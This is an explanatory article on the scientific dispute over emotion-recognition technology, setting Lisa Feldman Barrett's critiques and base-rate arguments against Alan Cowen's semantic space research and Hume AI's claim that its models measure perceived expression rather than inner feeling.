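# Critiques of emotion-recognition technology and Alan Cowen's replies

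## What emotion-recognition systems claim to do, and who disputes it

Emotion recognition uses software to label people's faces and voices with emotion words, such as "angry" or "amused". It is part of affective computing, the field that tries to make machines detect and respond to human emotions. In *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, Alan Cowen recalls technology companies asking for frustration detectors in voice assistants, defences against bullying on social media and tools to diagnose mental health conditions.

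Critics, including psychologists and AI policy scholars, object that a face or voice does not show what a person feels, and that nobody should make important decisions as though it did. Cowen, an emotion scientist who founded Hume AI and joined Google DeepMind in January 2026, replies that his models measure expressions and do not read inner states. In this dispute, an expression is an observable movement of the face or body, or a vocal sound, that people take to convey emotion, and an inner state is what the person is feeling, whether or not it shows.

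### From a feeling to a decision

Suppose a customer calls a company about a wrong bill. A few minutes in, a feeling, perhaps anger, makes their voice louder and sharper. Software on the line turns the sound into a label with a score, such as "anger, 0.8", and a person or an automatic rule acts on the label.

Vonage, which sells telephone software to businesses, markets a system of this kind, in which a bot analyses the caller's sentiment. If the analysis suggests the customer may be dissatisfied, the bot can alert a supervisor, depending on the company's own rules. The supervisor then coaches the agent by whisper or text chat while the customer is still on the line.

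Errors can occur at every step. A furious customer may speak very quietly, and a calm one may shout because the connection is bad. The software may score an unfamiliar accent as anger. A mistaken "angry" score does little harm if a supervisor listens in for a minute, but it does much more if the company uses it to rate the agent's work or to mark the customer as abusive.

Much of the scientific argument is about inferring the feeling from the voice. Psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call this reverse inference, meaning reasoning back from an expression to the emotion that supposedly caused it. One of their examples is a phone app that detects a frown and reports that the person is sad. The app needs the probability of sadness given the frown, which they write as p[sadness | a frowning facial configuration]. This differs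 from the probability of a frown given sadness, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose the call centre has 1,000 callers, of whom 100 are angry, and that 60 of the angry callers and 90 of the other 900 raise their voices. Angry callers are then six times as likely to raise their voices (60% against 10%). But only 60 of the 150 loud callers are angry, so software that labels every loud caller angry is wrong about 60% of them. Better microphones and bigger networks can improve the detection of loudness, but even perfect detection would leave this error rate unchanged, because people also raise their voices for reasons other than anger.

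### What vendors promised

In 2018, Microsoft advertised software on its website, called the Emotion API, that returned a confidence score for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, plus "neutral". The company described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". This claim matters because, if each emotion did have its own expression everywhere in the world, scoring a person's face would be a fairly good way to measure what they feel. Barrett and colleagues took the product as a promise to detect what an individual is feeling. They also named Affectiva, which sold emotion-recognition software, among the firms that claimed they could read emotions objectively from faces.

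Affectiva also worked on voices. Best Practice AI recounts how researchers built a detector for anger in speech. Recordings of emotional speech are scarce and expensive, so they adapted a network that had already learned to classify general sounds. They reported that it generalised well to English speech and worked on Chinese with a slight loss of performance. Results like these measure how often the software's output matches the labels on a set of recordings. Whether those labels match what the speakers felt depends on who supplied them and on what basis.

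Barrett and colleagues concluded that people do not express the commonly studied emotions reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. Companies describe newer products more carefully. Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use*, a product page put up since Cowen left the company, offers scores for vocal and facial expression and presents them as measurements of expression, not feeling. In its developer documentation, Hume AI suggests turning the scores into a sentence such as "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated" and feeding that to a language model. The word "sounds" limits the claim to the voice, but the easiest way for the model to use the sentence is to treat the user as frustrated. Hume AI also suggests that an application could pair people up if their expressions and language predict that they will get along.

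### Ekman's basic emotions and the coding of faces

Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, is the view closest to Microsoft's. It holds that evolution gave humans a few universal emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each with its own facial expression. *The Confrustion Constellation*, a 2025 article on confusion and frustration, adds that Ekman treats each of the six as a family of related states, with frustration belonging to the anger family.

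In this theory, each emotion has a prototype, a typical set of facial movements, and real expressions vary slightly from it. Supporters usually attribute larger departures, such as smiling in anger, to other causes, such as an effort to hide the emotion or display rules, the social norms about which emotions one may show. Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist who works in this tradition and is Cowen's main collaborator, wrote with Daniel Cordaro in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of muscle movements and every experience of an emotion. So hardly anyone in the field claims that an emotion always produces the same facial movements. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, though, the approach still treats the prototype as something like a fingerprint, from which an observer can identify the emotion.

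To study prototypes, researchers need a way to record facial movements. Ekman and Wallace Friesen published one in 1978, the Facial Action Coding System (FACS). It divides facial movement into numbered "action units" and ties most of them to particular muscles. Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips with the zygomaticus major, the main muscle of a smile, and unit 4 lowers the brows. The units describe movement only, so coding a lowered brow as unit 4 does not label it as anger.

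Linking facial movements to an emotion is a separate step, and researchers have linked different sets of movements to the same emotion. Barrett and colleagues compared several published versions of the anger face. One that Ekman, Levenson and Friesen used in 1983 combines units 4, 5, 7 and 23: lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. Darwin's 1872 description, translated into FACS, combines 4, 5, 24 and 38. A later cross-cultural study found a pattern with only 4 and 7. All the versions share only the lowered brow, and people also lower their brows when they are concentrating or confused.

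Software can now do the coding. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which Cowen worked on, researchers studied 45,231 filmed reactions and trained a neural network to score 31 action units and five other actions, such as putting a hand over the face. The network scored one frame per second, and the researchers averaged the scores over each video. A program like this can score movements without naming emotions, and the dispute begins when a program also assigns emotion words to them.

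### Barrett's constructed emotion

According to Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, emotions have no fixed expressions for a program to find, because the brain builds each instance of emotion to fit the situation from more general ingredients. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a 2026 article on emotion and memory, lists these ingredients as sensory information from outside the body, affective sensations from inside it, and the emotion concepts a person has learned from experience and their culture.

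Psychologists usually describe those inner sensations along two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something feels) and arousal (how calm or excited the person is). The customer with the wrong bill is probably low on valence and high on arousal, but so is someone facing a bear. On this account, one feels anger and the other fear because the brain interprets the sensation using the situation and what the person has learned about similar ones. The same customer might feel the same churning stomach as embarrassment on realising that the unpaid bill was their own fault.

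According to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, a 2025 meta-analysis, the theory holds that an observer likewise makes a best guess from all the available information, of which the face is only one part. Newer versions of basic emotion theory also allow for context, according to the same article, but still hold that a prototypical face signals a particular emotion. If Ekman is right, a camera pointed at the face may be enough for a vendor's system, with some allowance for people hiding their feelings. But the camera misses most of the information needed if Barrett is right, and a sharper picture of the face won't supply it.

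Some researchers have tried to reconcile the two theories. A recent proposal by van Heijst and colleagues would use basic emotion theory to explain emotions, as states that regulate the body, and constructed emotion theory to explain the feelings that arise from them. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that the theories mostly address different questions, one about how emotions evolved and the other about what causes feelings. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected this reconciliation. They argue that it misrepresents their theory and that the two are "intrinsically irreconcilable" because they start from incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation. The two camps may therefore not agree on what would count as a test of emotion recognition, so one good experiment may not settle whether it works.

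### Cowen's semantic spaces

Cowen and Keltner's semantic space theory starts from the data. Cowen told Dan Shipper in Every's *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions* that emotion scientists have tended to propose what emotions are and then look for confirmation. He prefers to collect thousands of expressions or experiences, ask people to describe them in many different terms, and use statistics to find the structure in their answers.

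The structure, or "semantic space", has three properties. The first is its dimensionality, the number of distinct kinds of emotion needed to account for people's answers. The second is how states are distributed among those kinds. They may fall into separate clusters, as anger and fear would on a strict reading of Ekman, or shade into one another. The third is which concepts describe the space best, specific ones like "amusement" or broad ones like valence and arousal.

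Cowen reports answers to all three. People reliably attribute 28 distinct emotions to expressions of the face and body, and 24 to brief vocal sounds such as laughs and gasps. When people watched 2,185 short videos, their reports of how they felt included at least 27 kinds of feeling. These kinds blend into one another, with a continuous gradient between fear and surprise, for example. Specific emotion words capture the pattern better than valence and arousal do. Cowen estimates that the few emotions psychologists have mostly studied capture only about 30% of the information that emotional expressions and emotion concepts convey.

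The 27 feelings come from people's reports of what they themselves felt, while the 28 facial emotions come from observers' judgements of other people's faces. A model trained on observers' judgements learns to predict what people would call an expression, but its training data don't show whether the person in the picture would agree.

Cowen also thinks that much of the older debate was against positions no one holds. In his view, everyone accepts that emotional behaviour is partly consistent and partly variable across cultures, and the useful question is which parts are consistent. It might be only valence (pleasantness) and arousal (excitement), with "amusement" varying between cultures once those two are accounted for. Or people in different cultures might agree about amusement beyond what their agreement about valence and arousal explains. Cowen argues that only large and varied datasets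 can show which is true.

How far this departs from Ekman is debatable. Cowen presents semantic space theory as an alternative to both older theories. But when Barrett and colleagues describe recent work in the basic-emotion tradition, they quote a paper by Keltner, Sauter, Tracy and Cowen that proposes more than 20 distinct expressions. In that context, Cowen's programme can look like basic emotion theory with more categories and less sharp boundaries between them.

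### The critics, and Cowen's route to DeepMind

Much of the scientific case against reading emotions from faces comes from Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University who was president of the Association for Psychological Science in 2019–2020. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and political effects, criticizes the industry that sells emotion-recognition systems. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group she co-founded, campaigns against "affect recognition", its name for systems that claim to detect emotions, personality or mental health, mostly from faces.

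Cowen, who says he came to the subject as a sceptical data scientist, did his early research on semantic spaces at the University of California, Berkeley. Technology companies approached him a few years into graduate school. At Google he helped to set up research on recognising emotional behaviour and to develop a neural network that predicted which emotions people would perceive in a facial expression. Cowen calls it the most accurate and nuanced algorithm of its time for measuring facial expression, but acknowledges that it did poorly on expressions that are rare in public video, such as disgust and fear. It also scored anyone in sunglasses as expressing pride. The researchers discarded many of its outputs, and scientists outside Google could not use it.

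Cowen says he started Hume AI because of those faults, after leaving Google in 2021. Seven months in, the company had collected 3 million judgements of 1.5 million pieces of emotional behaviour. Some judgements came from the people making the expressions and others from observers. A related non-profit, The Hume Initiative, drew up ethical guidelines, and Cowen told Every that he intended to check the company's uses of the technology against them.

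Hume AI (2026) announced on 22 January 2026 that it had agreed to license certain technologies to Google on a non-exclusive basis and that Cowen had rejoined Google. Wired first reported the arrangement with Google DeepMind the same day. According to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026), which drew on Wired's report, several key engineers also moved to Google. International Finance, also citing Wired, adds that the group will work on the voice features of Gemini, Google's AI model.

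Hume AI continues under a new chief executive, Andrew Ettinger, who came from the data supplier Appen. It now sells much of its voice data, evaluation and training infrastructure to other AI laboratories, and expected more than $100 million in revenue from that research business in 2026. Ettinger is therefore responsible for what the company has published since January, and those publications are not evidence of Cowen's views.

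## Does a face show what a person feels?

Software can infer a feeling from a face only if people move their faces in consistent ways when they feel something. Barrett and colleagues examined in their 2019 review whether people do. They tested what they call the common view, that certain emotions each have their own facial configuration and that other people can recognize the emotion from it. Many others besides technology companies rely on this view. American security agencies have used it to train staff to spot terrorists, preschools teach it from posters, and jurors look for remorse in a defendant's face.

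Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the simplified version of Ekman's theory that companies, courts and schools use, not for the theory itself. They focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, which have by far the most studies.

### What counts as evidence

A scowl is a reliable expression of anger if angry people usually scowl. It is specific to anger if people rarely scowl when they are confused or sad or have indigestion. Both results should generalise, that is, hold in other studies and populations. The scowl is a valid sign of anger only if independent evidence shows that the scowling person is angry.

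Barrett and colleagues adapted their cutoffs for reliability and specificity from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Keltner. Rates of 70% to 90% count as strong evidence for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Lower rates give it no support.

Hardly any study tests whether a face shows what a person feels, because nobody has an objective measure of an emotion such as anger to compare the face with. An angry person's skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and patterns of brain activity that identify an emotion in one study fail to do so in the next. So researchers mostly ask people what they feel, or assume, for example, that a snake causes fear. When they call an expression "accurate", they usually mean that two human judgements agree. But people may not notice an emotion or may lack words for it. A weak match between faces and reported feelings could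 therefore partly reflect poor reports.

### How often the expected face appears

In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to cause an emotion, ask how they feel, and code their facial movements. The psychologists Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled 76 studies of this general kind, with 4,487 participants. The correlation between the expected facial movements and the measure of emotion averaged .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For individual emotions it ranged from .06 to .45. Where researchers had counted how often the expected movements appeared during an emotion, the average was 22%, ranging from 11% to 35%. By the cutoffs above, that is weak evidence at best.

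Specificity is harder to assess, because most studies don't report how often the same face appears without the emotion. Some individual cases seem to count against the common view. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, whether a winner was interacting with the audience predicted a Duchenne smile better than how happy they said they were. Psychologists have long treated this smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips, as the sign of real happiness. Only 25 of the 119 winners in the larger study smiled this way.

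Barrett and colleagues graded the evidence for each population. The main grades were these:

| Population and task | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in developed countries, spontaneous movements | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults in developed countries, posed expressions | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in remote societies, spontaneous movements | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adults in remote societies, posed expressions | Weak to strong | Unknown |
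| Newborns, infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| People born blind | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |
| Adults in developed countries, picking an emotion word for a face from a list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in developed countries, naming the emotion in their own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |

People make the expected face for an emotion much more reliably when they pose it than when they feel it. When asked to show anger, fear or surprise, students in several countries made the expected face with moderate to strong reliability. They seem to share a belief about what an angry face looks like, so a system trained on posed photographs may learn that stereotype rather than the faces people make when they are angry. The last two rows of the table point to a similar problem with labels, since observers agree more when a researcher gives them a list of emotion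 words.

The infant studies gave some of the oddest results. When researchers held down one-year-olds' arms to make them angry, 24% made the facial movements proposed for anger and 54% made those proposed for surprise. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the movements for fear and 37% made those for joy. I'm wary of relying on that result, though, because some of the babies may have enjoyed the mask.

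Older children at home were easier to interpret. During quarrels and refusals, they raised their voices 42% of the time but scowled only 16%, so a microphone might have picked up more of their anger than a camera.

In the review's executive summary, Barrett and colleagues conclude that people make the expected faces for these six emotions more often than chance, but not reliably or specifically enough across situations, individuals and cultures for anyone to diagnose an emotional state from them.

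Some researchers dispute the evidence behind this. In 2023 Witkower, Rule and Tracy answered a later meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols with a comment titled *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. Part of the trouble is that "reliably" can mean either "more often than chance" or "most of the time". A correlation of .31 is reliable only in the first sense, but an app that diagnoses individuals needs something closer to the second.

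### From a scowl back to anger

Like the loud voices at the call centre, a scowl can carry information about anger and still be a poor way to diagnose it. An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this depends on how rare anger is. Suppose that 5% of people are angry, that 30% of angry people scowl, and that 5% of the others scowl too. Out of 10,000 people, 500 are angry, and 150 of those scowl. Of the 9,500 who are not angry, 475 scowl. The probability that a scowling person is angry is then:

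p(anger | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.24

People who scowl are almost five times as likely to be angry as people picked at random (24% versus 5%). But an app that labels everyone who scowls as angry mislabels 76% of them and misses 70% of angry people.

Meeting the cutoffs for strong evidence would not fix this. If 90% of angry people scowled and 90% of the others did not, 450 angry people and 950 others would scowl, so only 32% of scowlers would be angry. Most of the errors occur because anger is rare. If half the people in a group were angry, 86% of scowlers would be angry even at the original scowling rates. So knowing the situation can matter more than measuring the face better.

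### Cowen's answer: six emotions are too few

Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner gave their scientific answer in *Mapping the Passions*, which the same journal printed directly after the review. They argued that valence and arousal, like the six basic emotions, capture at most about 30% of the variance in people's emotional responses. On this view, weak results for six stereotyped faces do not settle how much people can convey through richer expressions.

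When someone looks down, turns away and smiles in embarrassment, a researcher checking only for six prototypical expressions may record a happy face without happiness and treat it as evidence that smiles are uninformative. Recording the head movement as well, and including embarrassment among the possible emotions, might reveal a fairly consistent pattern.

Barrett and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wrote that their conclusions extend to the other emotions scientists have studied, because they found nothing there that weakened their case. But they also wrote that too few studies had measured spontaneous faces during those emotions to conclude anything about reliability or specificity, so their conclusions about those emotions are much less secure than their conclusions about the six. Cowen's argument that six categories miss most of the variation does not show that the rest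 of it reveals what a person feels, and he needed new data for that. His argument is also no defense of products like Microsoft's, which sold scores for roughly the same six emotions.

### Did public statements go too far?

Keltner objects to how the debate reached the public. According to Hume AI's *Episode 25 Myths About Emotion Science* (2022), a podcast summary published while Cowen ran the company, Keltner discussed how public statements and articles that were not peer-reviewed had popularised the idea that expressions have "no meaningful correlation with emotion". The summary does not mention Barrett.

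This would misdescribe the 2019 review, in which Barrett and colleagues reported a positive average correlation and wrote that they were "not suggesting that facial movements are meaningless and devoid of information".

The complaint fits some of the publicity better. Northeastern Global News covered a 2021 study by Barrett's group under the headline *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, followed by "and neither can AI". The researchers used 604 photographs of professional actors playing out detailed scenarios that contained no emotion words, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. For 13 emotions, 839 volunteers rated the scenarios alone, another 842 rated the faces alone, and 845 rated the two together. Three experts also coded the facial movements.

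The actors portrayed the same emotion with many different expressions, and used similar expressions for different emotions. When volunteers saw a face with its scenario, their ratings depended mainly on the scenario. This is good evidence that context shapes how people interpret a face. It is weaker evidence about feelings, and doesn't fully support the headline, because the actors were performing for a photographer and nobody measured what they felt.

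Barrett's own popular writing is more careful. In an opinion article for *Scientific American*, republished by Pocket, she wrote that emotion AI systems detect physical signals, not emotions. But she also wrote that people in urban cultures scowl, fully or partly, about 35% of the time when they are angry, and she called the face "often a weaker signal" than others. Keltner's description does not fit that article either, because Barrett still treats the face as a signal.

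### Six million videos

Cowen, Keltner and four colleagues published *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* in *Nature* in 2021. They used a machine-learning system trained on human ratings of faces to analyze more than six million internet videos. They found that 16 kinds of facial expression occurred in similar contexts around the world.

In the article republished by Pocket, Barrett objected that the human raters could choose only emotion words, such as "angry", and not physical descriptions, such as "scowling". The researchers also had no objective way to confirm what the people in the videos felt, if they felt anything.

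The result survives the objection about words, because the same facial pattern would still turn up in the same contexts if the "anger" category were called "scowling". A more serious problem is that the *Nature* study didn't check what people felt. People might smile at weddings everywhere because they are happy or because guests are supposed to smile, and no one can tell which from videos alone. The judo winners, who smiled when they had an audience, show why the difference matters. The study is therefore evidence that people use expressions in similar ways across cultures, but only indirect evidence about what they feel.

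### Comparing faces with reported feelings

The study of 45,231 filmed reactions comes closer to testing the link between faces and feelings, because its participants also reported what they felt. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen and colleagues used 2,185 short videos of things like births, accidents, practical jokes and landscapes, with 1,332 participants in the English-language survey and 61 in the Japanese one. Participants watched on their own computers while a webcam recorded them, then picked from 34 emotions and rated the strength of each.

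Human raters and a neural network labelled the faces with emotion words. The researchers used those labels to predict the average feelings that people reported for each video, and tested the predictions on videos they had left out. The self-reports contained 21 distinct dimensions of emotion, and the faces predicted at least 12 of them. That is many more than six prototypes or two dimensions would suggest, which supports Cowen's argument in *Mapping the Passions*. However, the faces did not separate sadness from anger, or fear from anxiety. The overlap between sadness and anger might matter a good deal to a company that wants to detect angry customers.

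How well the prediction worked depended on how many faces went into it:

| Faces used to predict the average reported feeling | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| One person's recording | r = .26 | r = .14 |
| Average over many people | r = .70 | r = .80 |

The gap arises because people react differently to the same video. One American's recording captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American reaction, and one Japanese recording captured 3.1%. Averaging recordings cancels out individual quirks. If one recording captures a share *s*, the researchers' formula gives the share that *N* recordings capture as *Ns* / (*Ns* + 1 − *s*). For ten people, that is about 63% in the United States and 24% in Japan. A film studio could use this averaging to learn how audiences feel about a trailer, but it would not tell a call centre whether a particular customer is angry.

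Even the lower figures compare one person's face with the average person's report, so they don't measure how well a face reveals that person's own feelings. The researchers also compared people's faces with their own reports. About 70% of the variation in reported feelings that faces could explain was particular to the individual, so a person's face carries some information about their own experience. But the researchers could not say how accurately it reflects that experience, because they did not know how consistent each person's self-reports were.

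The faces also may not have been entirely natural. After people in a pilot said they had held back their reactions, the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have made the faces they thought they should make. Because posed faces fit the stereotypes much better than spontaneous ones, the results may overstate the link between face and feeling in everyday life.

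The comparison between countries partly supported Cowen. Predictions from a model trained on American faces had almost no correlation with Japanese participants' feelings (r = .01). After the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country tended to move their faces, the correlation rose to .67. They concluded that expressions mean largely the same thing in both countries but differ in intensity. A company that skips this adjustment could still get very bad results in a new market, and the Japanese sample was small, with only 61 people.

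Hume AI comes first in the paper's list of affiliations, which also includes Google Research. Cowen, who ran Hume AI at the time, helped design the study, analyse the data and write the paper. The company had an obvious interest in showing that expressions are informative. Still, the paper includes the weak figures for single recordings and states that its findings do not support the idea that facial movements are diagnostic of underlying emotional states, a point on which Cowen and Barrett agree.

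Barrett and Cowen still disagree about what more data can achieve. In Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (30 November 2026), Barrett explains why context matters, why machine learning has not settled how to classify emotions, and what gets lost when people sort feelings into tidy categories. Cowen has argued that large datasets can help settle such questions.

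## What Cowen says the models measure

Cowen does not claim to have software that reads feelings. According to Hume AI's summary of his August 2022 podcast with Keltner, he called it a misconception that people are building AI to "measure our emotions". He thought this misconception hinders efforts to make such technology more transparent, controllable and empathetic, while the technology is already learning about human expression by itself. He also thought it "a bit of a misdirection" to ask whether expressions reveal our emotions.

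Later interviewers still used some of the language he objected to. Dan Shipper, introducing Cowen on the podcast AI & I, described models that measure "expressions of emotion", but also an AI that can "interpret human emotions". The host of Big Technology Podcast said the episode would discuss why AI needs to learn to "read emotion".

The fullest statement of the distinction from Cowen's time at Hume AI is by his colleague Jeffrey Brooks (2024), who in *Can AI “detect” emotions?* called emotion detection "an impossible form of mind-reading". Brooks wrote that the company's models predict how other people would interpret an expression if they saw or heard it in isolation, and are not meant to predict what the person making it is experiencing.

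### How a score comes about

Each score starts with human raters. Researchers show them a face or play them a short clip, usually with no information about the person or the situation. The raters choose from a list of emotion words and say how strongly each one applies, often from 0 to 100. They get no definitions, because the company wants its labels to match ordinary usage. The researchers then average the ratings for each word.

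Suppose ten people hear a caller say, "This is the third time I've rung." Seven hear anger and rate it 80, 70, 90, 60, 80, 70 and 50. The other three hear none, which counts as zero. The ratings add up to 500, so the average is 50, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A neural network then predicts the average rating for every word on the list from the clip. Training adjusts the network to shrink the gap between its predictions and the real averages. After training on enough clips, it can predict the averages fairly well for a clip that nobody has rated, and those predictions are the scores. Hume AI's current product page gives the example of someone complaining, "I've been on hold for twenty minutes," with scores of 0.68 for frustration, 0.34 for tiredness and 0.12 for interest.

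The meaning of 0.68 is less clear. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for the older version of the service, describes higher values as indicating more intense movements of the face or changes in the voice, but also describes the score as proportional to the likelihood that a person would perceive the emotion. These two measures can differ. If all ten listeners had heard mild anger and rated it 50, the average would still be 0.5, even though every listener had heard some anger. The older scores could also fall below 0 or above 1, which a probability cannot do. In the documentation for the new version, Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API*, every score is a probability from 0 to 1.

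Models can also fail to predict what observers would say. In *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch describes several ways this happens with faces. In a single video frame, a mouth saying "cheese" looks like a smile. People watching would ignore the movement because they can tell the person is talking, but many programs count it as a smile. Lighting and camera height can also change the results.

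### Sounding angry and being angry

Even a perfect prediction of observers' judgements does not establish what the speaker feels. In the invented call centre described earlier, 150 of 1,000 callers raised their voices, and only 60 of those were angry. Suppose listeners would describe all 150 as angry, and a model gives each of them an anger score of 0.8. The model has measured expression well on all 150 calls, but anyone who concludes from the scores that the callers are angry will be wrong about 90 of them.

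If a caller who scores 0.8 for anger says they aren't angry and are calling from a building site, the score may still be correct, because it doesn't measure whether the caller feels angry. To find out how often a score of 0.8 goes with real anger, someone would have to ask the callers how they felt.

The company's tests have the same limit. Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, includes a comparison of 26 models on about 1,200 synthetic faces. Psychology experts had rated the faces, and the test measured how reliably each model ranked faces they had labelled amused, for example, above faces they had not. Hume AI's model came first. Synthetic faces have no feelings, so the result can only be about what viewers perceive. The voice models learned partly from more than 210,000 emotion-labelled recordings, which contain mostly performed speech,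 so an actor who performs fury convincingly should get a high score for anger.

Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* gives developers four scientific best practices based on this distinction. Developers should never assume a one-to-one mapping between experience and expression, and they should look beyond the top label, because expressions are often blends. They should test an application in each population that will use it, since the meaning and intensity of expressions vary between cultures. They should also use their own data to determine which signals matter, because anger on a football field sounds different from anger on a customer service call.

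That last practice lets a company use the scores without deciding what anyone feels. A phone company could check whether customers with high frustration scores cancel more often, and whether the scores predict cancellations better than the words alone. If they do, the scores are useful to the company even if half of those customers were not frustrated. But the company would need good evidence, and the minimum Hume AI recommends in its FAQ is low. For a custom model of this kind, it recommends at least 20 files, and generally 10 examples of each category. With ten customers who cancelled and ten who stayed, a pattern could easily be luck.

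### The dispute over 27 emotions

The labels also affect how much a developer can learn from the scores. People might reliably tell "awe" from "admiration", or the two might be separate labels only because both words were on the researchers' list.

This was part of a 2018 argument about Cowen and Keltner's finding that people report at least 27 kinds of feeling when they watch short videos. Cowen and Keltner had started with 34 emotion categories taken from earlier theories. They used the category names to search for videos, then had viewers describe their feelings by choosing among the same 34 categories. They analysed the answers with a new method, split-half canonical correlation analysis. Roughly, it divides the ratings into two halves and looks for patterns that appear in both.

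Barrett and colleagues objected that the method favours the categories it starts from. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) summarises their concern that the method would tend to recover how well people's ratings fit those categories rather than the underlying psychological dimensions. Cowen and Keltner replied in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, published the same year as the objection. They argued that their critics had conflated separate questions, such as how many dimensions there are and whether the boundaries between emotions are sharp. They also argued that scales like valence and arousal could not account for the feelings people had reported, which blended gradually into one another.

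The objection is partly right. The method could not have found a kind of feeling that viewers had no way to report using the 34 categories on the list. But it did not simply return the list, since it yielded 27 dimensions from those categories.

Lin and colleagues revisited the dispute because two of them, Yanting Han and Ralph Adolphs, had got a very different answer from the same videos. Han and Adolphs had asked people to rate their experience on 28 scales and found three dimensions: valence, arousal, and one they called generalizability.

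Lin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how each team decided how many dimensions to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that valence and arousal account for 80% of the differences between people's ratings, and that the difference between awe and admiration accounts for another 0.5%. Han and Adolphs would leave out that distinction because they wanted the few dimensions that explain most of the variation. Cowen and Keltner would count it because they kept any dimension that was statistically reliable, however little it added. Lin and colleagues call both approaches defensible, but they think the 27 dimensions show which concepts people can reliably tell apart, and that their own three describe most of what people experience.

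They are not neutral, since they are defending their own result, and Adolphs also co-wrote the 2019 review with Barrett. Still, their reading fits Cowen's account of his products fairly well. A model that predicts which words observers will use should keep the distinctions that observers make, even small ones. The 27 dimensions are less reliable as a count of the feelings people have.

### Copying faces in six countries

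The labels may also reflect English vocabulary, or raters' reactions to the people in the pictures. They may see more anger in some faces because of the person's age, sex or face shape, and a model trained on their ratings can learn the same bias.

In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to separate facial movements from the people making them. Cowen was the senior author, and Hume AI's research division is the first affiliation listed. The researchers took 4,659 photographs and asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to copy the expressions in front of a webcam, which produced 423,193 new pictures. The participants also rated each expression on 48 emotions and mental states, in English, Chinese, Amharic or Spanish. Another 7,957 people then rated the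 copies made in their own country.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from each copy, the average ratings that people in each country had given to the original expression and all its copies. A random mix of people had copied each photograph, so the network could not do this by learning that a certain kind of person looks angry. The training data also didn't indicate which words were translations of each other. The network made 288 separate predictions (48 words in each of six countries), so it could have linked the "joy" face in one country to "sadness" in another. The researchers then tested it on the original photographs, which were not used in training.

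Brooks and colleagues found 28 dimensions of facial expression that had a reliable meaning in at least one of six countries, and 21 of them had closely similar meanings in all six. Twelve of those, including anger, boredom and pain, matched the expected translation in every country. Some others differed a good deal. People in three countries associated one expression with awkwardness, but people in Ethiopia associated it with determination and people in Venezuela with craving. Overall, the 28 dimensions kept 63% of their meaning across the countries. The researchers attributed the remaining 37% to cultural differences, imperfect translation and sampling error, but could not say how much each contributed.

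This answers the worry about English and about the people in the pictures well, but it does little to answer Barrett's 2018 objection, because the participants again had to choose from the researchers' list and the researchers again counted the statistically significant dimensions.

The study by Brooks and colleagues also did not test whether faces reveal feelings. As the copiers imitated the expression in a photograph, they rated what they thought the person in it was feeling, not what they felt themselves. The paper calls these ratings "self-report", which is easy to misread. Brooks and colleagues state that they were studying what faces convey to observers, not which facial movements are definitive evidence of an emotional experience.

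The study also shows why the number of labels in a product can mislead. In Hume AI's *About the Science*, the company describes models with 48 outputs each for the face, for short vocal sounds and for tone of speech. Its published studies, including those it cites in Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI*, found fewer distinct meanings:

| Type of expression | Labels scored | Distinct meanings found |
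|---|---|---|
| Face | 48 | 28, of which 21 closely shared across six countries |
| Short vocal sounds | 48 | At least 24 among US English speakers |
| Tone of speech | 48 | At least 12 shared by English speakers in the US and India |

The last two figures are minimums, so some of the extra labels may still reflect real differences. But the separate scores a developer sees for "contemplation" and "doubt" may not be separate findings, because people in the mimicry study used one word or the other for the same expression, depending on their country.

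### What happens to the distinction in the products

After Cowen had left, Hume AI closed the older measurement service on 14 June 2026 and announced a replacement on 6 October. By November its developer documentation covered the new version, which scores 415 vocal and 48 facial expressions. Hume AI has described this version as being in limited release and suggests using it to "route or monitor a live call".

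On 2 November the company launched another product, the Audio Decision API. A developer submits a recording, a question and a list of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. One of the company's example questions, "Does the customer sound frustrated?", fits Cowen's distinction between sounding frustrated and being frustrated. But the same announcement, which Releasebot reproduces, also offers "identifying if the caller is frustrated".

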